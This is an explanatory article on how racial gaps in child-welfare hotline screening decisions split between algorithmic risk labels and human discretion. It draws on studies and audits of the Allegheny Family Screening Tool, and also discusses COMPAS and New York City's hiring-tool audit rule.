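# Risk labels and final decisions: measuring how much racial disparity comes from an algorithm and how much from the people who use it

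## How does a risk score become a decision, and where can a gap between groups arise?

Child-protection hotlines, bail courts and lenders often use a statistical model to rank cases and then leave the decision to a person. The model turns records about a family, a defendant or an applicant into a risk score, a number that ranks how likely some bad outcome is. The agency usually divides the scores at fixed points into a few categories called risk labels, such as "high risk", and shows the label to whoever decides. If Black families receive the "high risk" label more often than white families, the labels have a racial gap, or disparity, which is the difference between the two groups' rates in percentage points. The gap in decisions can be larger or smaller than the gap in labels, because people do not always do what the label suggests. To find out how much of the gap in decisions comes from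 the algorithm and how much from the people who use it, researchers have to measure both gaps and know where each one arises.

The most closely studied case is the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents. Its staff have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. According to the county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the model supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The county has published its methods and shared its data with outside researchers, so we can follow a single report from start to finish.

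### From the call to the score

A teacher, doctor, neighbour or relative who suspects abuse or neglect calls either the state hotline or the county's own. Pennsylvania law sorts these reports into two kinds. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county must begin investigating them within 24 hours. Reports of a risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, fall under General Protective Services (GPS), and hotline staff may decline to investigate them. CPS reports made up 21% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool scores CPS reports too, but the score plays no part in the decision. Some GPS reports also leave staff no choice, so Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers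 Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, dropped families with active or completed cases from their data.

For the remaining reports a caseworker, the call screener, questions the caller and looks up everyone named in the report in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links child-welfare files to jail bookings, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, among other sources. Screeners had this access before the tool existed. What they lacked, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe it, was guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not check whether they had looked at all. (Two of these three researchers helped to build the tool.)

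The screener rates the risk and the immediate safety of the children and then runs the model. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which contained two models. The placement model estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the re-referral model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not. Each model sorted children into twenty equal bands, so a placement score of 20 meant the top 5% of predicted risk. The screener saw only the highest score that any child on the report received from either model. If an older child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger sibling 7 and 11, the screen displayed 15.

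About one report in ten got no number, as of April 2017, because the county held nothing beyond basic demographic details on anyone involved.

### Labels, defaults and overrides

The screen also displayed a label: low for scores from 1 to 9, medium from 10 to 14, and high from 15 to 20. A fourth category, "mandatory screen-in", ranked above these. To screen in a report is to send it for investigation. The first version marked a report as mandatory when any child had a placement score of 18 or more, regardless of re-referral scores. A family with a re-referral score of 20 and a placement score of 12 would therefore have appeared as high risk, with a displayed score of 20 but no mandatory flag. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that they set the threshold to catch as many as possible of the children involved in fatal or near-fatal incidents. When they applied the labels to past reports,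 20% were low, 28% medium, 27% high and 24% mandatory.

The word "mandatory" was misleading, because hotline supervisors could override the flag if they documented their reasons. The flag worked as a default protocol, a rule that turns a label into the decision unless someone with authority overrides it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 61% of mandatory reports were screened in while the first version was in use, compared with 47% of high, 42% of medium and 31% of low reports. Supervisors therefore overrode the flag about four times in ten. Cheng and colleagues report a much lower override rate, 21%. They count children where the county counts reports, they leave out non-discretionary reports, and they use scores that the county recalculated after a technical fault had put wrong numbers on some screens until December 2017.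 These choices probably account for much of the difference, though nobody has reconciled the two figures line by line.

In November 2018 the county replaced the model. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, report that the second version kept only the placement model, dropped data on public benefits, and added birth records and the current allegations. The mandatory flag became the "high-risk protocol", and the county added a "low-risk protocol" that encourages the opposite decision. When either protocol applies, the screener sees its name but no score. The county has since changed which children the low-risk protocol covers. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, start their study period on October 27, 2019 because one such change took effect the day before. Allegheny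 County Department of Human Services (2024) defines the protocol more widely than the county originally did.

| | First version, from August 2016 | Second version, from November 2018 | Rules as of April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: investigate | Placement score 18–20 | Score 18–20 and a child of 16 or younger | Score 18–20 and a child under 16 |
| Default: do not investigate | None | Score 1–10 and every child 12 or older | Score 1–12 and every child 7 or older |
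| No default | All other reports | All other reports | All other reports |

At launch, the second version put 24% of reports under the high-risk protocol and 4% under the low-risk protocol. For the other 72%, staff saw only a numeric score and had full discretion.

The caseworker makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision. According to Cheng and colleagues, the caseworker settled on a recommendation before running the tool, which would make the supervisor the first person to decide after seeing the label. Either of them can ask for a field screen, a short visit to check on the child before the decision. Until 2016 the county required such a visit before staff could screen out any report involving a child of six or younger. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered that age to three. A comparison of the hotline before and after August 2016 therefore includes the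 effects of both this change and the tool.

Once the supervisor screens a report in, a different worker, based in a regional office, investigates it. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. The agency may then open a case and offer services, and a court may order the child's removal. Neither the investigator nor the court sees the score, so the tool can affect these later decisions only by changing which families are investigated.

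### Where a gap can enter

A gap between groups can first arise before any algorithm runs. Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population, yet more than half of the reports involve a Black child. The first figure is a share of residents and the second a share of reports with at least one Black child on them, but this difference in counting can explain only part of so wide a gap. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2019) called incoming reports the most racially disproportionate step in the whole process, and gave this as one reason for dropping the re-referral model. The gap could widen when the state sorts reports into CPS and GPS, though this seems to add little in Allegheny. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, 51% of CPS reports and 50% of GPS reports involve a Black child.

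A gap can also arise from the records, because the warehouse holds the most data on people who have used public services or spent time in jail. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, said in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the families his staff deal with will score higher than white middle-class families who have had less contact with public systems. The county left race out of the model, but the developers warned in 2017 that other predictors, such as criminal-justice history, correlate strongly with race.

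The score can add a further disparity because the model learns to predict removals, which are decisions of the child-protection system. If caseworkers and courts have been quicker to remove Black children than white children in the same danger, a model that predicts removal accurately will reproduce that difference in its scores. Cut-offs then turn the scores into labels, and two sets of cut-offs applied to identical scores can produce different gaps between groups. Finally, the screener and supervisor decide, and they may treat two families with the same label differently.

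Human discretion can also affect a case before it gets a risk label. In late 2017 the short-staffed hotline began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and some calls sorted as "likely not serious" turned out, a week or two later, to have high-risk scores. The county ended this practice and now monitors the flow of cases.

Dividing the final gap between labels and discretion separates only the last two of these points, the cut-offs and the human decision. The between-label part of the gap arises because the groups receive different labels, and the within-label part arises because people with the same label are treated differently. The labels include the effects of anything that happened earlier, in the reporting, the records or the score. If a supervisor followed every label, there would be no within-label part, but the decisions could still be deeply unjust. How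 much of the earlier gap reflects real differences in danger is disputed. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse when the child was Black, and others that trace much of the difference to poverty.

### Notation

A few symbols keep these pieces apart. Let G be the group, B for Black and W for white. L is the label on the screen. D is the decision, 1 if the county screens the report in and 0 if not. Y is the later outcome, for instance removal from home within two years. For each group g, write w_g(l) for the share of its reports with label l, and d_g(l) for the share of those reports that staff screen in. The group's overall screen-in rate is then

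r_g = sum over all labels l of w_g(l) × d_g(l),

and the gap in decisions is r_B − r_W. Gaps in the labels appear in the w terms, and unequal treatment under the same label appears in the d terms.

Studies also define the group variable G differently. Cheng and colleagues classify each child, and count a child as Black if the record lists Black alone or with any other race. Rittenhouse and colleagues classify the whole report, and count it as Black if at least one child on it is. A report on four children therefore counts four times in the first method and once in the second.

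The d terms also give a rough measure of pass-through, or how much a label changes the decision. Pass-through is 1 if staff always follow the labels and 0 if they screen in the same share under every label. In Allegheny's first version, the screen-in rate rose from 31% under the low label to 61% under the mandatory label, a difference of 0.30. The label did not cause all of that difference, because screeners had already noticed much of the danger by themselves. When the developers calculated labels for reports from before the tool, they found that screeners had sent 24% of the low group and 75% of the mandatory group for investigation. The old figures count children and come from different years, so they do not prove that the link between risk and decision weakened. Pass-through may also vary along the scale. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*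 (Wildeman, 2026) found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

Y is harder to measure. If the county screens a report out, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to a removal, and if it screens the report in, nobody learns what would have happened without one. The literature calls this problem "selective labels". Among children reported between 2010 and 2014, courts removed 13% of those whom the county had investigated within two years and 5% of those whom it had not. These percentages don't establish whether screeners had picked out the children in greater danger or whether the investigation itself made removal more likely. Gaps in L and D can be measured directly because both are recorded for every scored report, but any claim that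 risk justifies a gap depends on guesses about the missing outcomes.

### Points and ratios

Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports about group A and 100 about group B. In the first year it investigates 20 from A and 10 from B. The next year it hires more investigators and investigates 45 from A and 30 from B. The gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 15, while the ratio has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.5. An official could correctly report that disparity rose by half or that it fell, depending on which measure they used.

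The ratio also depends on whether one counts the families screened in or those screened out. Group A's screen-out rate was 80% against B's 90% in the first year, a ratio of 0.89, and 55% against 70% in the second, a ratio of 0.79. By that measure the groups moved further apart. The gap in points is the same size whichever outcome one counts, and it can be split into label and discretion parts that add up to the total, so it is the better default here. Ratios are more useful for rare events. Only 5.4% of the GPS reports in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data led to a removal within three months, and with rates that low a difference of two points is large.

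A third unit, the percentage change in a gap, also causes confusion. The county's 2024 paper describes an 83% reduction in the disparity for the highest-risk reports, which means the gap fell from 10.6 points to 1.8.

### Three regimes

Studies of Allegheny compare three ways of running the hotline. In the first, screeners decide without the tool, as they did before August 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince begin this period in January 2015, just after an amended state law changed the reports coming in, while Rittenhouse and colleagues go back to 2010. Screeners in those years could already search the same data warehouse. Researchers can still sort their cases by risk because the county has calculated the scores the tool would have given to old reports.

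In the second regime, which has operated since, people make decisions using the tool. It has included several models and at least three sets of default rules, so a finding about 2017 may not hold for 2020.

Allegheny County has never let the tool decide alone and says it never would. The tool-alone case is a benchmark for the decisions that would follow if staff always obeyed the label. Every d is then 0 or 1 and the same for both groups, so only the w terms can produce a gap. Comparing people alone with people and tool together tests what changed when the tool arrived. Comparing people and tool together with the tool alone tests how human discretion changes the gap in the labels, and Cheng and colleagues found a gap of 9 points with people involved and 20 points without them. A tool can narrow the gap that people used to produce even while people narrow the gap that the tool would produce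 alone.

The benchmark has a weakness, however, because researchers have to supply part of the decision rule themselves. The county set a default for mandatory screen-ins, but none for medium labels or for high labels below the mandatory threshold. Cheng and colleagues counted every score of 15 or more as an investigation, partly because this came close to the number of investigations that the county actually carried out. A different cut-off would give a different algorithm-only gap from the same scores.

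## How do cut-offs and design choices create a gap in the labels?

Moving a cut-off changes the gap in labels between two groups even when nobody's score changes. Suppose an agency scores two groups of people and the scores in each follow a bell curve of the same width, but one group's average is 0.4 standard deviations higher. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average. A random person from the lower-scoring group would still outscore a random person from the other group 39% of the time. The agency must choose the score at which the label "high risk" begins.

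| Cut-off, counted from the lower group's average | Lower group's share with the label | Higher group's share with the label | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 91.9% | 7.8 points | 1.1 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 65.5% | 15.5 points | 1.3 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 6.7% | 13.6% | 6.9 points | 2.0 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 points | 2.4 |

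If the agency raises the cut-off from the lower group's average to 1.5 standard deviations above it, the gap in points falls by more than half, while the ratio climbs from 1.3 to 2.0. The gap in points peaks at just under 16, when the cut-off is midway between the two averages. The ratio keeps rising with the cut-off because the share of people above it shrinks faster in the lower group. An agency that keeps its top label for rare, extreme cases therefore tends to have a smaller gap in points and a larger ratio than one that gives the label to half its cases. Comparing two tools' gaps means little unless both tools give the label to a similar share of people.

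Two groups with the same average risk score can still be labelled high-risk at different rates. If both groups' scores followed bell curves and one curve were 20% wider, a cut-off 1.5 of the narrower group's standard deviations above the shared average would label 6.7% of the narrower group high-risk and 10.6% of the wider one. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed this with simulated scores in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, then studied real defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model that didn't use race to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and chose the single cut-off that would detain 30% of defendants. It would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, partly because Black defendants more often had prior arrests, which strongly predict new ones.

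To detain an equal share of each racial group, the county would need a separate cut-off for each. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would then rise by 9%, because the county would detain some lower-risk people and release an equal number of higher-risk ones. They add that US courts would probably apply their strictest constitutional review to race-specific cut-offs.

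### The outcome a model predicts

Cut-offs apply to scores that may already differ between groups, by an amount that depends on what the developers chose to predict. Allegheny's model predicts removal from home, but on its current web page the county calls the score an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". A court may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and many children suffer harm that no court hears about. Using the same cut-off for everybody will not correct any bias the scores inherit from past removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The Michigan figure can't be applied directly to Allegheny, but it gives a reason to doubt that removal is a neutral stand-in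 for harm.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it stopped predicting re-referral because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A hostile relative can repeatedly report a family that has done nothing wrong, whereas removing a child requires a judge's order. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly argue that heavy policing of a neighbourhood can inflate arrests for minor offences, and they think arrests for serious violence are less open to this distortion. Predicting a rarer, more serious event therefore avoids some of the bias in the records. But once a tool influences which families the county investigates, it also influences which children the courts remove, and developers may later train the next model on those removals.

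### The ACLU audit of the Allegheny tool

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tested several of the developers' choices. The county gave them the weights of the model in use in July 2021 and records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables. These records were nearly the same data that the developers had used for the second version. The auditors calculated the scores that the July 2021 model would have given to the old reports, then applied the county's high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default at scores of 18 and above. Their figures therefore describe simulated labels, and the county had switched to a newer version of the model by the time they published.

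One design choice is the rule that turns several children's scores into one label. If every child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores are independent, the chance that at least one child reaches that threshold is 15% in a family with one child, 28% with two, 39% with three and 56% with five. Real siblings share parents and records, so their scores are correlated and the chance still rises with family size, but more slowly. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports involving Black children tend to list more children, and more young children.

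In the audit, Black and non-Black children received most individual scores at similar rates, except at the two ends of the scale. Once the auditors gave each household a single label, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households fell under the high-risk protocol. Family size does not explain all of this gap, because Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size. Among reports with five or more children, the shares were 47.4% for Black households and 30% for non-Black households. The comparison by size is harder to interpret because the auditors followed the county in counting a household as Black if anyone on the report was recorded as Black, so households with more people on the report were more likely to count as Black.

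The rationale for the highest-score rule is that the county already required staff to assess every child on a report before the tool existed, and the developers considered it "somewhat arbitrary" to mark one child as the alleged victim. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical family of three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. The developers also reported the model's accuracy by child. When the auditors measured it by household, which is closer to how staff use the tool, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false alarms and larger racial differences in both.

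The auditors found juvenile-probation records on 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of others, and county-jail records on 65% and 40%. The model also used behavioural-health records, which can reveal a disability. These come only from public services, so a parent who pays for private therapy has no such record. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health record, and those with the record scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, which changes the default decision.

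The ACLU auditors retrained the model without the records to see what they contributed. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random child whom a court later removed above a random child whom no court removed. The full model had an AUC of 0.739. The AUC was 0.737 without juvenile-probation data, and the same without any variable recording whether someone had "ever" been in jail, on probation or eligible for benefits. Also dropping the behavioural-health data still lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

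These results support the auditors' claim that keeping such records was a policy choice, since the developers could have left them out with almost no loss on their own measure. They also suggest that leaving the records out does little to narrow the gap. Without the "ever" variables, the difference between Black and non-Black households with five or more children fell only from 17.4 points to 15.6, probably because other variables carry much of the same information. The AUC is also a limited measure here because it averages over every possible cut-off, while the county acts at only a few. Two models with equal AUCs may therefore put different families under the high-risk protocol.

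The auditors asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023, but had received none when they published. A county spokesman also declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms, according to the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023). The developers answered some questions by email. Their 2017 report had called a statistical threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary", and they told the reporters this referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables more than five years earlier. When asked why their Los Angeles model omitted criminal history and ZIP codes while their Pittsburgh model kept such data, they pointed to their published methods.

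The county has defended the disability-related data more directly, saying that these records can help predict whether a court will remove a child (Fortune, 2023). The retrained models weaken that argument, because their ranking was barely worse without the records. The county also told the Associated Press that parents with disabilities may need additional support, but that is a stronger reason to offer help than to raise a score that leads to an investigation. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool omits the audit.

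### Calibration

Defenders of risk tools often answer complaints about unequal labels by saying that a label means the same thing for everyone. The technical term is calibration. If S is the score, Y the outcome and G the group, a score is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = W)

for every value s. In words, among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10, came close to this standard in Broward County. Of defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

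Calibration does not limit how many people from each group get each score. In the bell-curve example, both groups could have perfectly calibrated scores and the agency would still label 13.6% of one group and 6.7% of the other high-risk. A calibrated score also does not guarantee a calibrated label. Suppose that children who score 18, 19 and 20 have a 30%, 35% and 40% chance of removal, whatever their race. If 60% of the high-risk children in group A score 20 and 20% get each of the other two scores, their average chance of removal is 37%. If 60% of those in group B score 18 and 20% get each of the other two scores, their average is 33%. The average risk of high-risk children therefore differs between the groups, which will matter when we ask whether unequal treatment under one label is evidence of bias.

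A dishonest designer can also create a gap while keeping the labels calibrated. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. The designer uses prior arrests and similar information to sort Black defendants into low, average and high risk, with a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of reoffending. The designer ignores that information for white defendants and labels them all average. Every label is accurate, since people labeled average reoffend 20% of the time in both groups, but the court detains every Black defendant in the high group and no white defendants. If 40% of Black defendants were low risk, 40% average and 20% high, the detention rates of two equally risky groups would differ by 20 percentage points.

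The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had built a real tool this way, but warned that carelessness could have a similar effect. Allegheny's data have some of the same imbalance, though it is unintentional. The warehouse holds less information on families who pay for private care, so the model has less basis for identifying the dangerous homes among them. Checking the calibration of the scores would not reveal this. It would take an examination of the inputs and a test of how much better the model could sort the families in each group with fuller records.

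### Separating the prediction from the cut-off

If the labels differ between groups, some of the difference may come from the predictions and some from the cut-off applied to them. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a way to separate the two. In its hypothetical example, a company has hired 49% of the women and 51% of the men who applied, and it trains a model on those decisions using only gender. The model gives each woman a score of 0.49 and each man a score of 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which is all of the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

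For each person they define the margin complement,

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S,

where t is the cut-off and 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches it and 0 if not. M is the amount by which the cut-off pushes a person's prediction up or down. Each man has M = 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 and each woman has M = 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. Because the label equals S + M for everyone, the averages add up too:

gap in labels = gap in average scores + gap in average M.

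In this example, the 100-point gap in the labels is made up of 2 points from the scores and 98 points from the cut-off. The 2 points would remain if the company hired by lottery and gave every applicant a chance equal to their score. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.9, both groups would pass, and the labels would have no gap despite the 30-point gap in the scores.

The method needs predicted probabilities. Allegheny's bands from 1 to 20 are only ranks, so an analyst there would have to start from the model's underlying probabilities. The cut-off's contribution could be large in Allegheny. Gerchick and colleagues note that fewer than half of the children with the top score end up in foster care, so the high-risk protocol takes a probability that is usually below 0.5 and rounds it up to 1.

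Plecko and Bareinboim then divide both parts of the gap by causal path. Race may be linked to a prediction directly, indirectly through something it influences, such as education, or through factors it is associated with but does not cause, such as age. They prove that, if the score is the best possible prediction and their causal diagram is right, the gap in scores equals the gap in real outcomes along every path. Any gap the cut-off adds was then not already present in the outcomes. The condition on the diagram is demanding because it assumes there are no unmeasured common causes. In child protection, the "real outcome" is also a decision to remove a child from home, so a gap inherited from it may still reflect the prejudice of earlier caseworkers and judges.

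On the Broward data, they found that race had no significant direct effect on reoffending but did have one on the COMPAS score, and that a 50% cut-off added pronounced effects along all three paths. They also analysed intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital under a rule that would keep the riskier half in the most acute unit. Race by itself lowered Black patients' chance of a place, and the cut-off lowered it further, while the indirect and associated factors raised it. A single figure for the gap in labels would have hidden these opposing effects.

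US discrimination law tolerates some practices with unequal effects if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that regulators state whether this permission covers only the gap in the predictions, which they call weak business necessity, or also the gap that the cut-off adds, which they call strong business necessity.

### What an audit of labels can establish

An auditor with the scores, the cut-offs and each person's group can measure the gap in labels, recalculate it under other cut-offs or with other records, and estimate how much accuracy each alternative would lose. The accuracy estimates are less certain than the rest, because the auditor sees each person's outcome only under the decision actually made. None of this requires knowing how staff responded to the labels.

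New York City requires a limited audit of this type. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool that has not had a bias audit within the past year, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule took effect in July 2023. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each race and sex category's scoring rate, which is the share of the category that scored above the median. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring category, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains. The calculation uses only the tool's output, so it does not cover whom the employer interviewed or hired.

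For tools that select or sort candidates, the selection rate can reflect a recruiter's choice as well as the tool's output. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, explain that the rate counts, for each category, the people who advance to the next stage of hiring or to whom the tool gives a classification. The tool produces the classification, but a recruiter may decide who advances. The rule does not require the auditor to report the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's choice side by side, and without both figures nobody can tell from the audit whether recruiters narrowed the gap or widened it.

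Using the median can also mislead. In the earlier example of two bell curves, suppose the groups are of equal size and a high score now helps a candidate. Then 42.1% of the lower-scoring group would be above the median, against 57.9% of the other group, an impact ratio of 0.73. If the employer interviewed only people above the second-highest cut-off in the table, the impact ratio for interviews would be 0.49, but the audit would still report 0.73.

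Even an audit at the employer's or agency's true cut-offs cannot bound the gap in decisions. If Allegheny's staff investigated every household under the high-risk protocol and no others, the gap in investigations would equal the simulated gap of 13 points. If they ignored the labels, the gap in investigations could be any size, and none of it would come from the labels.

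## What gap would the labels produce if nobody could override them?

To work out what a hotline would have decided if it had followed every label, researchers choose a cut-off score and count every case at or above it as investigated and the rest as screened out, whatever the staff decided. The share of each group counted as investigated is that group's screen-in rate, and the difference between the two rates is the algorithm-only gap. Researchers then compare this gap with the gap in the real decisions on the same cases.

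### The first 21 months in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues made this calculation for reports from August 2016, when the county introduced the tool, to 13 May 2018. Their file had 51,750 entries, one for each child on each report, covering 33,613 children and 24,250 reports. They counted a child as white only if the record listed no other race, which gave them 26,123 entries for Black children and 21,623 for white children.

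The researchers set the cut-off at 15 partly to match the real number of investigations and partly because the "high" label begins there. They inferred that "high" meant "investigate" and "low" meant "screen out" from the colours on the screen (green for low risk, red for high) and from interviews with staff in 2021. One caseworker wrongly believed that staff had to investigate every high-risk report. Five caseworkers and a supervisor said they did not know what a medium score meant or did not find it helpful. The benchmark counts medium scores as screen-outs.

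If nobody had been able to override the labels, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

Staff narrowed the gap by overriding the rule in different directions for Black and white children, though they overrode it at similar rates (about 35% for Black children and 37% for white children). They screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the rule and investigated another 13.1% against it, which lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 9 points. They screened out 17.6% of white children against the rule and investigated another 19.5% against it, which raised the rate for white children by about 2 points. (The published text gives 29.5% instead of 19.5%, but that is the share of white children whom both the rule and the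 staff would have screened out. Only 19.5% fits the paper's totals.) Staff told the researchers that they weighed the details of the allegation and discounted long histories with public agencies.

### The re-run on corrected data

On 19 April 2022 county employees told the researchers that the department used different files and exclusions in its own analysis. The variable that identified individual children contained errors, and the county had a better marker for families with an active case. The county sent new files on 27 April. Two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, which repeated every calculation. The new exclusions also removed truancy-court referrals and people who were not children, and the file shrank by 31%.

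| | First analysis | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, all races | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Labelled high or mandatory, Black / white | 71.0% / 50.9% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Labelled mandatory, Black / white | 36.9% / 22.5% | 32.5% / 20.8% |
| Labelled low, Black / white | 9.1% / 22.9% | 10.3% / 24.2% |
| Really investigated, Black / white | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Investigated before the tool, Black / white | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
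| Accuracy, tool alone / staff with tool | 51.0% / 46.5% | 48.4% / 50.4% |

The main result held. The gap was 17.9 points under the tool alone and 7.1 points in real decisions, a difference of 10.8 points, compared with 11 before. The gap in mandatory flags was 11.7 points. These label shares are probably the best available measure of how the first version of the tool sorted Black and white children, but they are based on scores that the county recalculated after the technical fault, so screeners never saw some of the flags.

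One finding that disappeared was a rise in investigations. In the first analysis, the share of children investigated rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each race after the tool arrived, but in the re-run the rates hardly changed. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that claims about the overall screen-in rate are sensitive to which reports a researcher excludes.

The accuracy comparison reversed in the second analysis. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

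The measure may explain the reversal. Most reported children are neither removed nor soon reported again, so investigating fewer of them tends to raise accuracy. Even among children with a score of 20, only 35.5% had either outcome in the first data set, and a county that screened out all of them would have been "accurate" 64.5% of the time. Staff investigated 58% of Black and white children in the first analysis and 47% in the re-run, while the share the tool alone would have investigated barely changed. Staff accuracy should therefore have risen whether or not they chose the right families. Selective labels also distort the measure. When the rule would have investigated a child whom staff screened out, the researchers judge the rule by what happened without an investigation.

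### Comparing the same number of investigations

The corrected data also undermined one of the two reasons for setting the cut-off at 15. The rule would have sent 58% of all children for investigation. Among Black and white children combined, it would have sent 59%, while staff investigated 47%. The county would have needed about a quarter more investigations to follow the rule, so the 17.9-point gap is for a larger and more expensive hotline than the one that produced the 7.1-point gap.

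As in the bell-curve example, the size of a gap depends on how far down the ranking the county goes. To find out whether selection is more unequal when people decide or when the labels alone determine the outcome, we have to compare the two with the same number of families selected.

The published label shares allow a rough correction. If the county had investigated every child labeled mandatory, then picked at random from the other high-risk children until it reached the actual number of investigations, it would have had to pick 61% of that second group.

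| Who is investigated (re-run data) | Share of Black and white children together | Black | White | Gap | Gap minus real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the low label | 83% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 points | 6.8 |
| High and mandatory labels | 59% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 10.8 |
| All mandatory, and 61% of other high by lot | 47% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 15.5 points | 8.4 |
| Mandatory labels only | 27% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points | 4.6 |
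| Real decisions | 47% | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 0 |

At equal volume, the labels still produce about twice the real gap, but volume accounts for roughly 2.4 of the 10.8 points by which staff appeared to narrow it. A lottery only roughly approximates a higher cut-off, which could give a somewhat larger or smaller gap. The last column shows that, for the same children and the same real decisions, staff reduced the gap by anywhere from 4.6 to 10.8 points depending on the rule, because the county never specified what most labels should lead to.

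In their first analysis, Cheng and colleagues checked every cut-off from 10 to 20, including the mandatory threshold. All of them gave a larger gap than the staff's decisions, and 15 gave the second-largest. The evidence that the labels alone would widen the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much they would widen it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) ranked 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 by score and counted the highest-scoring as investigated, up to the number staff had screened in. Under this rule, the county would have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap was therefore 6 points wider under the tool alone.

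They made the same comparison by neighbourhood poverty. The tool alone would have sent 65% of reports for investigation if they involved a child from a neighbourhood where at least a fifth of households were poor, and 54% of other reports. Staff sent 58% and 57% respectively, so the gap nearly disappeared.

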